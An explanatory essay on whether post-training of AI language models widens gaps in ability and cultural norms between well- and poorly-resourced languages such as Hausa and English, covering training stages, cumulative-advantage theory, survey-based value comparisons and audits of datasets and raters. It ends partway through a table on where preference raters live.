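# Does post-training widen the gaps between languages and regions in AI models?

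## How a language model acquires its languages and its norms

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time by estimating which piece is likely to come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and one assistant may serve people in dozens of languages. Companies build the models in two broad stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, mostly web pages. In post-training, the company turns that model into an assistant using example answers, ratings and automatic rewards. The web has far more English than almost any other language, so models come out of pretraining much stronger in some languages than in others. Post-training could widen those differences, narrow them or leave them unchanged.

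A person in Kano, in northern Nigeria, writing in Hausa, and a person in Ohio, writing in English, might ask the same assistant whether having children is a duty towards society. More than 94 million people speak Hausa, according to *NaijaS2ST* (2026), which presents a test set for speech translation. The person in Kano may get an answer in good or clumsy Hausa. Separately, the answer may resemble what people tend to think in Kano or in Ohio. Each stage of training affects both the quality of the Hausa and the views in the answer.

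### The training stages

Pretraining uses unlabeled text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After trillions of such steps, the parameters encode spelling, grammar, many facts, and much of what people say on contested subjects. For the user in Ohio, the training text included sermons, sociology papers and many forum arguments about childlessness. There was much less text for the user in Kano. *Parallel Tokenizers* (2025) lists 10.7 gigabytes of Wikipedia text in English and 108 megabytes in Hausa, about a hundredth as much. But Hausa speakers also benefit from the English text, because one set of parameters serves every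 language and some of what a model learns in one language carries over to others.

Pretraining produces a base model. Given the question about children, it may answer or write the next item of a questionnaire, since both are plausible continuations.

Engineers make consequential choices even at this stage. They pick the web pages, the filters that remove junk, the software that guesses which language a page is in, and how many times the model trains on text in scarce languages. They also choose the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, cite OpenAI's figures showing that the tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o reduced a sample of Hindi from 90 tokens to 31. Fewer tokens make the same conversation faster and cheaper.

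Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. The developer assembles prompts paired with the answers it wants, and training makes those answers more probable. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, give the standard objective, which is to minimise the average over all the examples of

−log π(y | x)

where x is the prompt, y the wanted answer, and π(y | x) the probability that the model assigns to that answer after that prompt. Somebody has to supply y. For the question about children, a writer might produce a few even-handed sentences calling it a personal choice on which cultures differ. The model then picks up the format, the politeness and the stance together, because the objective does not separate them. Developers decide which languages the prompts are in and whether to hire native writers, generate answers with another model or translate existing English ones. Translation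 may well give the user in Kano an assistant that replies in Hausa, but the reply it learned is one that somebody composed with English speakers in mind.

In preference tuning, the training signal is a comparison. Suppose the model drafts two replies. Reply A calls parenthood a private decision, and reply B calls it an obligation to family and community. A rater picks A. From many such choices the developer can train a reward model, which gives any reply a numerical score r. The usual formula ties the scores to the choices:

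probability that a rater prefers A to B = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. The developer then runs reinforcement learning, often with an algorithm called PPO. The model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training raises the scores, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model as it was before this stage. With human raters, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It replaces the score with β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], where π_ref is a frozen reference copy of the model and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy.

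A rater in Kano might have picked B. The developer decides who rates, in which languages and under what written instructions. Some developers hand the rating to another AI model that applies a list of principles, so whoever drafted the list sets the rules. A reward model also produces scores for text in any language, including languages in which nobody has rated any replies. If the comparisons were mostly in English, the scores that steer the Hausa replies are extrapolated from ratings of English ones. OpenAI wrote in 2023, in a passage that Kazemi and colleagues quote, that most of GPT-4's alignment data was in English.

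Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the rater with a program. No program can check the answer to the question about children, but one can check a sum, such as what seven measures of rice cost at 450 naira each. The program rewards replies that contain 3,150. The reward is the same whether the model worked the problem out in Hausa or in English, so unless the developer adds a separate reward for staying in the user's language, training favours whichever working language yields more correct answers. Here too, people choose the problems and the languages they appear in.

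### What "well-resourced" means

Researchers sort languages into resource tiers, and the scheme they cite most often comes from 2020. Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, placed about 2,500 languages on two axes. One is unlabelled text, which they measured by the number of Wikipedia pages. The other is labelled data, meaning text to which people have added translations, grammatical tags or correct answers, which they measured by counting the datasets in two large catalogues. They counted datasets and not the examples inside them, because tasks differ so much in appetite: a translation system then needed millions of examples and a question-answering system around a hundred thousand. Six classes came out. (The number of languages in class 3 comes from *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022), which reprints the scheme.)

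| Class | Name | Resources | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Virtually no text or labelled data | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Some text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Navajo |
| 2 | Hopefuls | A small set of labelled datasets | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Irish |
| 3 | Rising Stars | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
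| 4 | Underdogs | Text to rival class 5, less labelled data | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
| 5 | Winners | Plenty of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Japanese |

The resources available for a language are not proportional to its number of speakers. Joshi and colleagues compare two unnamed official languages with 29 million and 18 million native speakers. The larger has 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 entries in the catalogues, while the smaller has 5,500 articles and 2 entries.

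The two axes correspond loosely to the two stages of training. Pretraining uses unlabelled text, and post-training uses prompts and ratings, which are a newer kind of labelled data. Class 3 languages have the text but not the labelled data, so if post-training favours languages that already have labelled data, the damage should show in class 3. However, a 2020 catalogue of grammatical tags is a poor guide to who now writes the answers used to train chatbots.

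Later schemes mostly count web text. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) sorts languages by their share of one of the regular web snapshots published by Common Crawl, a non-profit. French and Spanish, at about 4.5% each, are high-resource along with English, while Hindi, at 0.20%, is medium and Yoruba, at 0.0009%, is extremely low. *BYOL* (2026) counts words in a cleaned collection derived from Common Crawl. A language with more than 100 billion words is high-resource, and one with 5 million or fewer is extremely low. Other researchers count tokens, but the count depends on the tokenizer. OpenAI's Hindi sample is 90 tokens with one tokenizer and 31 with another.

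There is no standard cutoff for calling a language low-resource, so the term may cover different languages in different papers. Kazemi and colleagues apply it to languages that make up less than 0.1% of online content, and only 38 languages exceed that threshold. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), on machine translation for 1,600 languages, counts documents paired with a translation, and its top tier requires more than 50 million pairs. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) notes that Kiswahili and most other African languages fall in the bottom three Joshi classes, and argues for revising those classes using Common Crawl sizes.

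Two further cautions apply to claims about post-training. First, researchers use web counts to estimate what a model read, because developers rarely publish their training data. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) uses them because none of the developers whose models it tests had released that data, and it warns that real exposure may differ substantially between model families. Second, *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, describes its top tier as the languages for which every frontier model gets specific post-training. This is a sensible way to predict which languages will work well, but using it to test whether post-training widened the gap is circular, because the top tier is itself defined by post-training.

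### Language, country and culture

Gaps between languages differ from gaps between countries, though the two are easy to confuse. Hausa is spoken mainly in northern Nigeria and southern Niger, and *NaijaNLP* (2025), a review of research on Nigerian languages, also lists Ghana, Cameroon, Benin, Togo, Chad, Ivory Coast and Sudan as places where people use it. Within Nigeria, many people use other languages. Interviewers for the World Values Survey (2024) spoke to 1,237 Nigerian adults, 675 of them in English, 352 in Hausa, 170 in Yoruba and 40 in Igbo. Many Nigerians will therefore use AI assistants in English. Improving an assistant's Hausa would do little for them, but they could be affected a good deal by a change in whose norms its English answers reflect.

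Text in a language does not necessarily carry its speakers' culture. *The first large scale collection of diverse Hausa language datasets* (2021) notes that earlier Hausa resources relied on formal writing from news sites, notably the Hausa services of the BBC and Voice of America. Their text is real Hausa, but its publishers are British and American. A model could learn Hausa grammar from such pages and still learn little about how a family in Kano argues about marriage.

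### Ability and norms

A model's ability in a language is whether it understands questions, does arithmetic correctly and writes sentences that a native speaker would accept. Its norms concern whose judgments its answers resemble. Bhatia and colleagues separate the two by the type of prompt. "What is the current immigration rate?" has a factual answer, while "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" calls for a judgment. For prompts of the second kind, they record whether the model's reply supports the proposal, opposes it or stays neutral.

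A model's language ability and its norms can change independently. Post-training might make the model's Hausa fluent for the user in Kano while shifting the content of its answers towards the views of people in Ohio. More ability is better, and a test of it usually has an answer key. There is no such key for norms, because a reply that matches the views of most Nigerians will put off a minority, and a developer might have decent reasons for not matching the majority on some questions. Poor language ability can also distort measurements of norms, because a model that misreads a Hausa question will still return an answer, and a researcher may record that answer as an opinion.

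### The World Values Survey as a yardstick

Many researchers use the World Values Survey to determine whose judgments a model's answers resemble. Ronald Inglehart, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, started the survey in 1981, and teams of social scientists have since run it in more than 120 societies. In the seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022, most countries had to reach an effective sample of at least 1,200 adults, and each national team had to translate the questionnaire into every language spoken by at least 15% of the population.

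The question about children is one of its items. Respondents rate their agreement that having children is a duty towards society, from 1 (agree strongly) to 5 (disagree strongly). In the Nigerian sample, 76% agreed. In the United States file of the World Values Survey (2024), 10% agreed and 55% disagreed. These percentages are unweighted, so they are not population estimates, but weighting is unlikely to close a gap this large.

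The survey itself is uneven. Nigerians were interviewed face to face around the start of 2018, while Americans answered online or by telephone. In a quarter of the Nigerian interviews, other people were close enough to follow the conversation. Wave 7 did not cover Niger, so Hausa speakers there are missing. Translation also shifts meanings. A native speaker who checked the Hausa questionnaire for Kazemi and colleagues pointed out that *ta'addanci* means terrorism and not simply crime.

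Comparing a model with a population takes several decisions, and Kazemi and colleagues' procedure shows most of them. They grouped the human answers by country and language of interview and dropped any group with fewer than 175 respondents, which kept Nigeria's 352 Hausa interviews but excluded its 170 Yoruba interviews. They then put 94 of the survey's questions to the model in the same language, told it to respond as a citizen of the country would, and averaged three runs. With that instruction, the test measures what the model knows about a country's people, which is closer to ability than to norms. To learn which norms a user meets by default, a researcher has to leave the instruction out.

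Scoring also needs care. Kazemi and colleagues count an error when the model's answer differs from the human average by at least half of that average. On the question about children, the raw counts give averages of about 2.0 for Nigerians and 3.7 for Americans, so an answer must be off by about one point to count as an error for Nigeria, but by about 1.8 for the United States. A model that answered "agree" for Americans would pass. Averages also hide disagreement, since a mean of 3 can come from a population with no strong feelings or from one evenly split between agreeing and disagreeing. Comparing the full distribution of a model's repeated answers with that of people's answers keeps this information.

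## Cumulative advantage and how it could work in model training

Well-resourced languages would pull further ahead with each round of post-training if their existing lead caused them to gain more from it. Sociologists call this process cumulative advantage and first described it among scientists. *The Matthew Effect in Science* (Merton, 1968) drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly told her that famous scientists get too much credit, and unknown ones too little, for comparable work. This happened mainly when a famous and an obscure scientist wrote a paper together or made the same discovery independently. Merton named this the Matthew effect, after a Gospel verse in which those who have much receive more and those who have little lose even that.

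Merton then extended the idea from credit to funding and students. Research centres with a strong record receive far larger budgets, and their prestige attracts promising students. Six American universities had trained 22% of the people with doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, but 69% of those who later won a Nobel prize. He described the principle as "the rich get richer at a rate that makes the poor become relatively poorer". The poor may also be gaining, but more slowly than the rich.

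The 69% could also have come about without cumulative advantage. If the most able students choose those six universities, most laureates will have studied there even if the universities did nothing for them. Similarly, English may lead in every generation of models because its existing lead causes further gains, or because English speakers have more money than other speakers every year.

DiPrete and Eirich (2006), in *Cumulative Advantage as a Mechanism for Inequality*, found that sociologists used "cumulative advantage" to mean several different things. In the strict, path-dependent sense, the current level itself causes later gains, so an early accident can have lasting effects. In a looser sense, groups merely gain at different rates for some persistent reason. The two call for different remedies. If a charity donated a million excellent Hausa examples to an AI company, strict cumulative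 advantage would mean that the assistant's Hausa improved, more people used it in Hausa, and the gains continued after the donation had been used up. If Hausa merely gained at a slower rate, the donation would improve it once, but it would then keep falling behind as before, and only a continuing subsidy would help. Researchers can examine the two processes separately, as *Cumulative Advantages and the Emergence of Social and Ethnic Inequality* (2012) did for pupils in 136 school classes by analysing path-dependent growth and the role of social status in turn.

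### Constant ratios and growing gaps

Let x be the amount of some resource that a language has, such as good example answers, and let it grow at the rate

dx/dt = a·xᵖ

where a is a positive constant and p describes how strongly growth depends on the current amount. Give a second language a smaller amount y and the same a and p. What happens to the gap depends on p.

| Value of p | Difference, x − y | Ratio, x / y |
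|---|---|---|
| More than 1 | Grows | Grows |
| Exactly 1 | Grows | Stays the same |
| Between 0 and 1 | Grows | Shrinks |
| 0 | Stays the same | Shrinks |

With p = 1, growth is proportional to the current level. A language with 1,000 examples and one with 100 might both grow by 50% in a round, to 1,500 and 150. The difference rises from 900 to 1,350, but the ratio is still ten to one. With p = 2, the percentage growth rate rises with size. If the larger language grows by 50%, the smaller one grows by only 5%, and the ratio rises to just over 14 to one.

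Allison, Long and Krauze (1982), in *Cumulative Advantage and Inequality in Science*, showed that a mathematical model of cumulative advantage does not imply increasing relative inequality unless the rate of accumulation differs from person to person. They also followed cohorts of chemists and biochemists over their careers. Inequality increased in the number of publications but not in citations to all of a scientist's earlier work. A gap can widen on one outcome and not on another that seems closely related, which is a good reason not to use the number of datasets as a measure of what a model can do.

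Chance also matters, and the standard illustration is an urn model. Price's *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976) starts from one by the mathematician George Pólya. Someone draws a ball at random from an urn of red and black balls, then puts it back with another of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely on the next draw.

Suppose an AI company chooses each project by drawing a ball from an urn, where red balls stand for projects in language A and black balls for projects in language B. The urn starts with one ball of each colour, so either language is equally likely to get the first project. If red is drawn, it goes back with another red ball, and red's chance on the next draw rises to two in three. After two draws the urn is equally likely to hold three red and one black, two of each, or one red and three black. In the long run every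 split is equally likely, and the language that ends up ahead has three quarters of the projects on average, even though only the early draws distinguished it from the other.

If A instead starts with three balls and B with one, A's expected share is 75%, however long the drawing continues. B still ends up with the larger share in one run out of eight. The leader's expected share rises only if the feedback is stronger than proportional. If the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls, for example, A's chance on the first draw is 9 in 10 and its expected share after that draw is 78%. Under this rule, all draws after some point are the same colour.

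Price thought Pólya's version was too harsh for most real cases because each failure makes another more likely. A scientist who publishes nothing this year does not become worse at publishing as a result. In Price's version, only a success adds a ball. If an urn starts with one ball of each colour, the chance of another success after n successes is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. If each urn drops out at its first failure, half of all urns have at least one success and one in a hundred has at least 99. The resulting distribution is close to a power law, in which a few members hold most of the total.

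Both versions have counterparts in model training. Adding English examples need not make a model's Hausa worse. But when a company has a fixed budget for writers and raters, spending more on one language leaves less for the others.

### Testing whether success causes success

To test whether early success causes later success, a researcher needs to compare people who differ only in their early success. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, found such people among applicants for the Dutch national research council's €250,000 early-career grants. Reviewers score the proposals, and everyone above a fixed line gets a grant. Applicants just above and just below the line are nearly equal in merit, so which of them get grants is close to luck.

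Of the applicants just above the funding line, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of those just below it. Not counting the first grant, the narrow winners had received €40,000 more in funding than the narrow losers after four years and about €180,000 more after eight. No other pair of neighbouring ranks showed such a jump, so a hidden difference in talent is an unlikely explanation.

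Part of the effect arose because fewer of the losers applied for a mid-career grant (40%, against 59% of the narrow winners). If the losers had applied as often as the winners and succeeded at their own usual rate, about 15% of them would have won one instead of 10%, closing roughly a third of the gap with the winners' 26%. The first grant produced no detectable increase in publications or citations, even though its winners went on to receive more funding. These results come from one national programme, and the effect may well be smaller elsewhere.

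Arnout van de Rijt, one of the three researchers, had earlier led experiments that gave people early success regardless of merit. The experiments took place on Kickstarter, Epinions, Wikipedia and Change.org (Healy, 2014, *Success Breeds Success up to a Point*). Stony Brook University's *Study Shows Success Breeds Success* reports that recipients went on to have more success than non-recipients, but that giving them more initial help did not increase their later success. *Success Breeds Success in Collective Political Behavior*, which describes a later petition experiment, found that more initial signatures did lead to more later ones, but the effect was small. These results show that early success can lead to further success, though the effect is often weak.

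### From one model to the next

For cumulative advantage to operate through post-training, three things have to be true:

1. Languages differ in ability before post-training starts.
2. A language that starts higher gains more from the same post-training.
3. The results bring in users, revenue or data that give the leading language more in the next round.

Each part of the argument for cumulative advantage needs its own evidence, and the initial difference is the easiest to establish. Roy and Roy (2026), in *Structural Silence*, note that Bengali has about 285 million speakers but accounts for less than 0.5% of web content. They describe a loop in which more data make better models, better models attract users and investment, and these lead to further development. They give figures that support the start of this loop but only assert the rest. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in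 *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, suggest a similar cycle because language resources follow a power law, but very unequal distributions can also arise without feedback.

Reinforcement learning is one way a higher starting score could lead to a larger gain, because a model can be rewarded only for replies it actually writes. Suppose the model makes eight independent attempts at each maths problem and is rewarded for the correct ones. If the base model is right 30% of the time in English, it will get at least one correct reply on 94% of problems. If it is right 1% of the time in Hausa, that happens on only 8% of problems, and training has nothing to reinforce on the rest. But a model that almost always succeeds also has little left to learn, so a language in the middle might gain more than English or Hausa.

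Languages can gain unequally from post-training for reasons other than their starting levels. A developer who buys a hundred English examples for every Hausa one will see English improve more, wherever the two languages started. In DiPrete and Eirich's terms, that could be only a difference in rates. To isolate the effect of the starting level, an experimenter has to give both languages post-training of the same amount and quality, then compare the gains.

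The best-known argument for feedback concerns users. Xie and Avila (2024), in *The Social Impact of Generative LLM-Based AI*, argue that pioneering companies keep an advantage even after others can copy their technology, because people who have learned to use one product find it hard to switch and their conversations give the company data for improving it. The two sociologists call their analysis speculative, and they are writing mainly about companies and countries. Only the point about data applies to languages inside one company's model. The difficulty of switching keeps a customer with the company whether she writes in Hausa or English, but each conversation is in a particular language, so a company with many English-speaking users learns a great deal about what people ask in English and how they react to the answers.

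Even this happens only if the company trains on the conversations and has too few good examples without them. The case of the Dutch grant losers suggests another route. Hausa speakers who get clumsy answers may switch to English or give up, and the company then sees little demand for Hausa and collects few conversations in it. That would create a feedback loop even if nobody at the company had decided to neglect the language.

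How far the gap grows depends on the strength of the loop. Suppose that an increase of one point in the gap in this generation of models causes a further increase of k points in the next. An initial gap G that sets off the loop then grows towards

G / (1 − k), as long as k is less than 1.

With k = 0.5, a 10-point gap grows by 5 points, then 2.5, then 1.25, and approaches 20. With k = 0.1, it levels off at about 11. Only a k of 1 or more makes the gap keep growing until something outside the loop stops it, such as the maximum score on a test. *Cumulative (Dis)Advantage and the Matthew Effect in Life-Course Analysis* (Bask and Bask, 2015) stresses that a process with an upper limit can still magnify small differences and make it hard to catch up. It also quotes a later warning by Merton that "the extrapolation of local exponentials is notoriously misleading".

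Bask and Bask distinguish how each person fares over time from the gap between people. Two people can both gain while the gap between them grows. A Hausa speaker in Kano, for example, may get a better assistant every year and still fall further behind an English speaker in Ohio.

### What it costs to serve a language

A company that wants good Hausa answers has to find native writers and raters, build tests and check the results. Most of this cost is fixed, about the same for a thousand users as for ten million. Xie and Avila say that AI development in general requires a huge initial investment while an additional user costs almost nothing, so companies in large markets can recover their costs more easily. Additional users do add costs for a chatbot, since every reply uses computing power, and a language that the tokenizer cuts into more pieces costs more to serve. But the fixed costs still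 favour large and rich markets.

The break-even point is

extra users needed = fixed cost / yearly profit per extra user

where profit means revenue minus the cost of running the model for that user. Here is an example with invented numbers. Languages A and B each have 50 million speakers, and post-training either one properly costs $2 million for a model that will be in use for a year. An extra user brings in $10 of profit in language A, where incomes are high, and $0.50 in language B.

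| Invented case | Fixed cost | Profit per extra user | Extra users needed | Share of speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | $2 million | $10 | 200,000 | 0.4% |
| Language B | $2 million | $0.50 | 4 million | 8% |
| Language B, weak base model | $4 million | $0.50 | 8 million | 16% |
| Language B, cheap synthetic data | $100,000 | $0.50 | 200,000 | 0.4% |

The first two rows differ only in how much money the speakers bring in. If the company serves A and skips B for that reason year after year, the languages improve at different rates, but an earlier lead need not cause the difference. In the third row, the starting level also matters. The base model is so weak in B that the company must buy twice as much data to reach the same quality, which leaves it further from breaking even. An early investment in a language may also make later ones cheaper, because the company already has the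 tests and knows whom to hire.

The calculation applies only to those trying to make a profit. A government or a university can pay the fixed cost for a language even if the revenue would never cover it.

### Forces that help weaker languages catch up

The last row of the table shows that if a strong model can write or translate training examples at a small fraction of the cost of human writers, language B needs no more users than language A did. But the model has to be good enough in B to write useful examples, and it may not be in the weakest languages. In that case, synthetic data could help languages in the middle of the range most.

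Diminishing returns also favour the weaker language, and they can keep the gap in ability stable while the gap in resources widens. If every doubling of the number of examples added 5 points to a test score, a language with 1,000 examples would gain 5 points from another thousand, while a language with 100,000 would gain less than a tenth of a point. If both collections grew by 50%, both scores would rise by about 3 points, so the gap between the scores would stay the same even though the difference in the number of examples had grown by half.

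Transfer between languages is probably the most important of these forces. If a model learns from English examples how to lay out a proof or admit uncertainty, it may also do so in Hausa, without anyone paying for Hausa examples. How much carries over has to be tested by experiment.

Drawing on English text may improve a model's ability in other languages but also bring in the norms of that text. In December 2023, Xie and Avila put the same questions to ChatGPT in English, Chinese, Japanese and Burmese. The Burmese answers differed relatively little from the English ones, though some were incoherent, and they surmised that ChatGPT was relying on English text. If they are right, Burmese speakers were getting knowledge that Burmese text alone could not have supplied, along with the attitudes in the English text. Synthetic examples carry the same risk, since the views in them come from the model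 that generated them.

### Five possible effects on a gap

Post-training can do five things to a gap between two languages. The scores below are invented percentages of correct answers.

| Effect | Before (A, B) | After (A, B) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplify | 60, 50 | 80, 60 | The gap grew from 10 points to 20 |
| Preserve | 60, 50 | 75, 65 | The gap stayed at 10 points |
| Compress | 60, 50 | 75, 72 | The gap shrank to 3 points |
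| Create | 50, 50 | 75, 60 | Equal abilities became unequal |
| Reveal | 26, 26 | 75, 55 | A gap that already existed became visible |

Post-training can create a gap between languages or reveal one the base model already had. The scores look alike in both cases, because they are similar across languages before post-training and different afterwards. A base model often fails to answer in the required format, so on a test with four options it may score close to 25%, the same as guessing, in every language. It might still know far more in language A than in language B. Once post-training has taught it to answer questions, that difference appears in the scores, and a careless reader would conclude that post-training created it.

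Researchers can guard against this by testing the base model in ways that do not depend on following instructions. They can put several solved examples in the prompt, so that the likely continuation is another answer in the same format. Or they can check whether the model assigns the correct option a higher probability than the wrong ones, without asking for a written answer. The opposite error is also possible if the base model fails on the format only in B, because post-training will then seem to have closed a knowledge gap that did not exist.

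Whether the gap widens also depends on whether it is measured in absolute or relative terms. Suppose post-training raises the score in language A from 60 to 80 and the score in language B from 30 to 45. The gap grows from 30 to 35 points, but B's score rises from 50% to about 56% of A's.

| Scale | Before | After | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in points | 30 | 35 | Wider |
| Ratio of scores, A to B | 2.0 | 1.8 | Narrower |
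| Ratio of error rates, B to A | 1.75 | 2.75 | Wider |
| Ratio of scores above guessing, with four options | 7.0 | 2.75 | Narrower |

All four rows describe the same results. Language B's score rose by half and A's by only a third, so the ratio of scores fell. But A's error rate halved, from 40% to 20%, while B's fell from 70% to 55%. The difference in points is the natural choice for someone who asks ten questions a day, because it shows how many more wrong answers a speaker of B gets. Error rates are more informative for someone deciding whether an assistant is reliable enough to use unsupervised. No scale is right for every purpose, but a researcher who picks one after seeing the results can usually reach the conclusion she wants, so it helps when papers report each language's scores before and after.

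Tests with a low ceiling make gaps hard to measure on any scale. If A already scores 95, it can gain at most 5 points, so the gap in points will almost certainly shrink when B improves. The smaller gap may reflect the test more than the two languages, because harder questions could show A still pulling ahead.

Gaps in norms can be measured by comparing how far a model's answers are from those of each population. On the survey question about children, Nigerians averaged about 2.0 and Americans about 3.7. A hypothetical base model that averages 3.0 is 1.0 away from Nigerians and 0.7 away from Americans. If post-training moves its average to 3.5, those distances become 1.5 and 0.2, and the gap between them grows from 0.3 to 1.3. A model's ability can improve in both languages at once, but if it gives everyone the same answer to this question and its average lies between those of the two populations,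 it cannot move towards Americans without moving away from Nigerians.

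## Audits of training data by language and region

Collecting far more training examples in one language than in another would widen the gap between them, even if every language gained equally from each example. Researchers can check how unequal the data are without running a model, by counting datasets, the people who rated answers, or the words in the text. These audits cover only the data that developers publish.

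### Published models and datasets over time

Occhini and colleagues counted what developers share on Hugging Face, the main website for publishing models and datasets. They recovered the site's listings for December of each year from 2020 to 2025 from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and matched them to a list of 6,003 languages. They then ranked the languages by number of models and fitted a power law,

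x(k) = C / k^α

where x(k) is the number of models for the language at rank k, C is a constant, and α sets how steeply the numbers fall.

The ranking of languages by number of models needed two exponents. For models in 2025, α is 0.89 near the top and 1.69 further down, and the two fitted lines cross near rank 116 (Maithili). A language at twice the rank has about 46% fewer models in the upper part and 69% fewer in the lower part. Nearly all the languages above the crossing point are official languages of a state or an international body, so they have schools, publishers and civil services that keep producing text. English has about ten times as many models as the fit predicts. It gained up to 50,000 new models in a year, while languages at the bottom, such as Kwangali in Namibia, gained about four.

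The Gini coefficient measures such inequality on a scale from 0, when every language has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one language has almost everything. Occhini and colleagues get 0.910 for all models and datasets, and 0.966 when they count only those that list a single language. The second figure is higher because a developer can label one model with a hundred languages, and excluding such models removes much of what small languages appear to have.

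Across the 1,732 languages with at least one model, the number of speakers accounts for only 30% of the variation in the number of models (R² = 0.304, on logarithmic scales). A language with twice as many speakers tends to have only about 24% more models. Nigerian Pidgin has some 85 million speakers and 10 models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers in France, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. One reason is that the European Union funds its minority languages. Enthusiasm also plays a part. Microsoft released a translator for the invented language Klingon in 2013, when Somali and Igbo had none.

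Occhini and colleagues conclude that rich languages are getting richer, but their formal test could hardly have given any other result. They count the hypothesis as supported if the fitted line slopes significantly downwards. They had already sorted the languages from most models to fewest, so the line would slope downwards unless every language had the same number of models.

The power law also doesn't show how the inequality arose. Suppose the number of models for a language depends on the product of its speakers, their incomes, their internet access and the number of engineers among them. Multiplying several independent factors gives a few very large values and many tiny ones, so the curve on a plot like this one would also get steeper with rank, without any feedback. Occhini and colleagues' regressions are consistent with this explanation. A combined measure of wealth, education and internet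 access predicted the number of models, and so did a combined measure of the digital resources a language already had. The first result is what one would expect if languages gained models at different rates for lasting reasons, which is DiPrete and Eirich's looser sense of cumulative advantage. Strict cumulative advantage could still be contributing as well.

A better test would use the yearly listings to check whether languages with more models also grow by a higher percentage. Gains of 50,000 and four do not show this, because both could be the same percentage of very different starting totals. Occhini and colleagues tabulate how far each year's counts depart from Zipf's law, the power law with an exponent of 1. For models, the departure rose from 0.417 in 2020 to 1.130 in 2023, then fell to 0.668 in 2024. But this measures the shape of the distribution, and counts that follow Zipf's law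 exactly are still very unequal.

Counts of models also don't measure quality. Occhini and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat a model's presence on the site as a sign that somebody made an effort. The 50,000th English model of the year adds almost nothing for English speakers, and one good multilingual model could help Hausa speakers more than dozens of poor Hausa models. The listings also mix speech recognisers with chatbots, and base models with post-trained ones. They show that the absolute gap in effort has grown very large, but not which stage of training the effort went into.

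### Where post-training data come from

*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) is an audit of nearly 4,000 public datasets from 1990 to 2024. Volunteer researchers in the Data Provenance Initiative traced the datasets back to their makers by hand. About 3,700 are text datasets of the kind developers use in post-training, for supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning.

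Text was the most concentrated of the three media by makers' country, with a Gini coefficient of 0.92, compared with 0.86 for speech and 0.74 for video. Datasets made by North American and European organisations held 93% of the text tokens, while those made by African and South American organisations held less than 0.2%. The number of languages and countries rose every year, to 608 languages and 67 countries across all three media, but the Gini coefficients by country had not changed significantly since 2013. Concentration by language had not changed significantly either, except that text had become more evenly spread across language families. Longpre and colleagues attribute the improvements to a few very large multilingual projects. Most of the datasets that followed were in one language, so concentration stayed high.

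These flat Gini coefficients are consistent with the widening gap on Hugging Face, because proportional growth increases absolute differences without changing the coefficient. The two teams also counted different things, since Longpre and colleagues selected datasets that were widely used. For post-training data up to 2024, the best public evidence shows that the relative gap stayed large, but does not show that it grew.

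The sources of training text changed faster than its geographic distribution. Model-generated text grew from less than 0.1% of the volume of encyclopedia text in 2020 to 10% by 2024. Most of the models that generated it came from OpenAI. This growth may not have helped the languages in which models are weaker. Only 23% of synthetic datasets included any translation, compared with 72% of other datasets, so developers may have used synthetic text mostly for other purposes.

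The location of a dataset's makers does not show which country the data represents. Nwatu, Amare and colleagues (2026) recorded the two separately in *AtlasNLP*. They used language models to search the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers in computational linguistics, and collected 13,462 records of new datasets. The papers gave direct evidence of the country represented for 18.2% of the records. Including indirect evidence, such as a dialect specific to one place, raised the share to 26.0%. They could not establish any country for the other 74.0%.

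Much of the difficulty comes from English, which appears in 71% of the records with no country and 50% of those with an explicit one. A dataset labelled "English" could describe life in Ohio, Lagos or Manchester, and the paper usually doesn't specify which. Most of the literature therefore doesn't show whether Nigeria's share of English training data has risen or fallen.

Where records identify both the country a dataset represents and the country where its makers were based, the two often differ. Of 37 records that represent Nigeria, only 8 (22%) had a maker based there, compared with 60% for the United States and 75% for China. A Nigerian researcher at a British university counts as British, so some makers based outside Nigeria may know the country very well. Nwatu and colleagues warn that a country missing from the Anthology may have datasets elsewhere, and they make no claims about change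 over time.

### Who rates the answers

Preference tuning depends on raters, and the chipmaker NVIDIA has published where its raters live. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions helped judge the 40,476 pairs of answers described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

| Part of the dataset | Share of comparisons | Raters in the United States | Next largest groups |
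|---|---|---|---|
| General | 46.0% | 57.3% | Britain 16.9%, Canada 10.8% |
| Science and mathematics | 12.2% | 58.9% | Britain 17.0%, Canada 10.2% |
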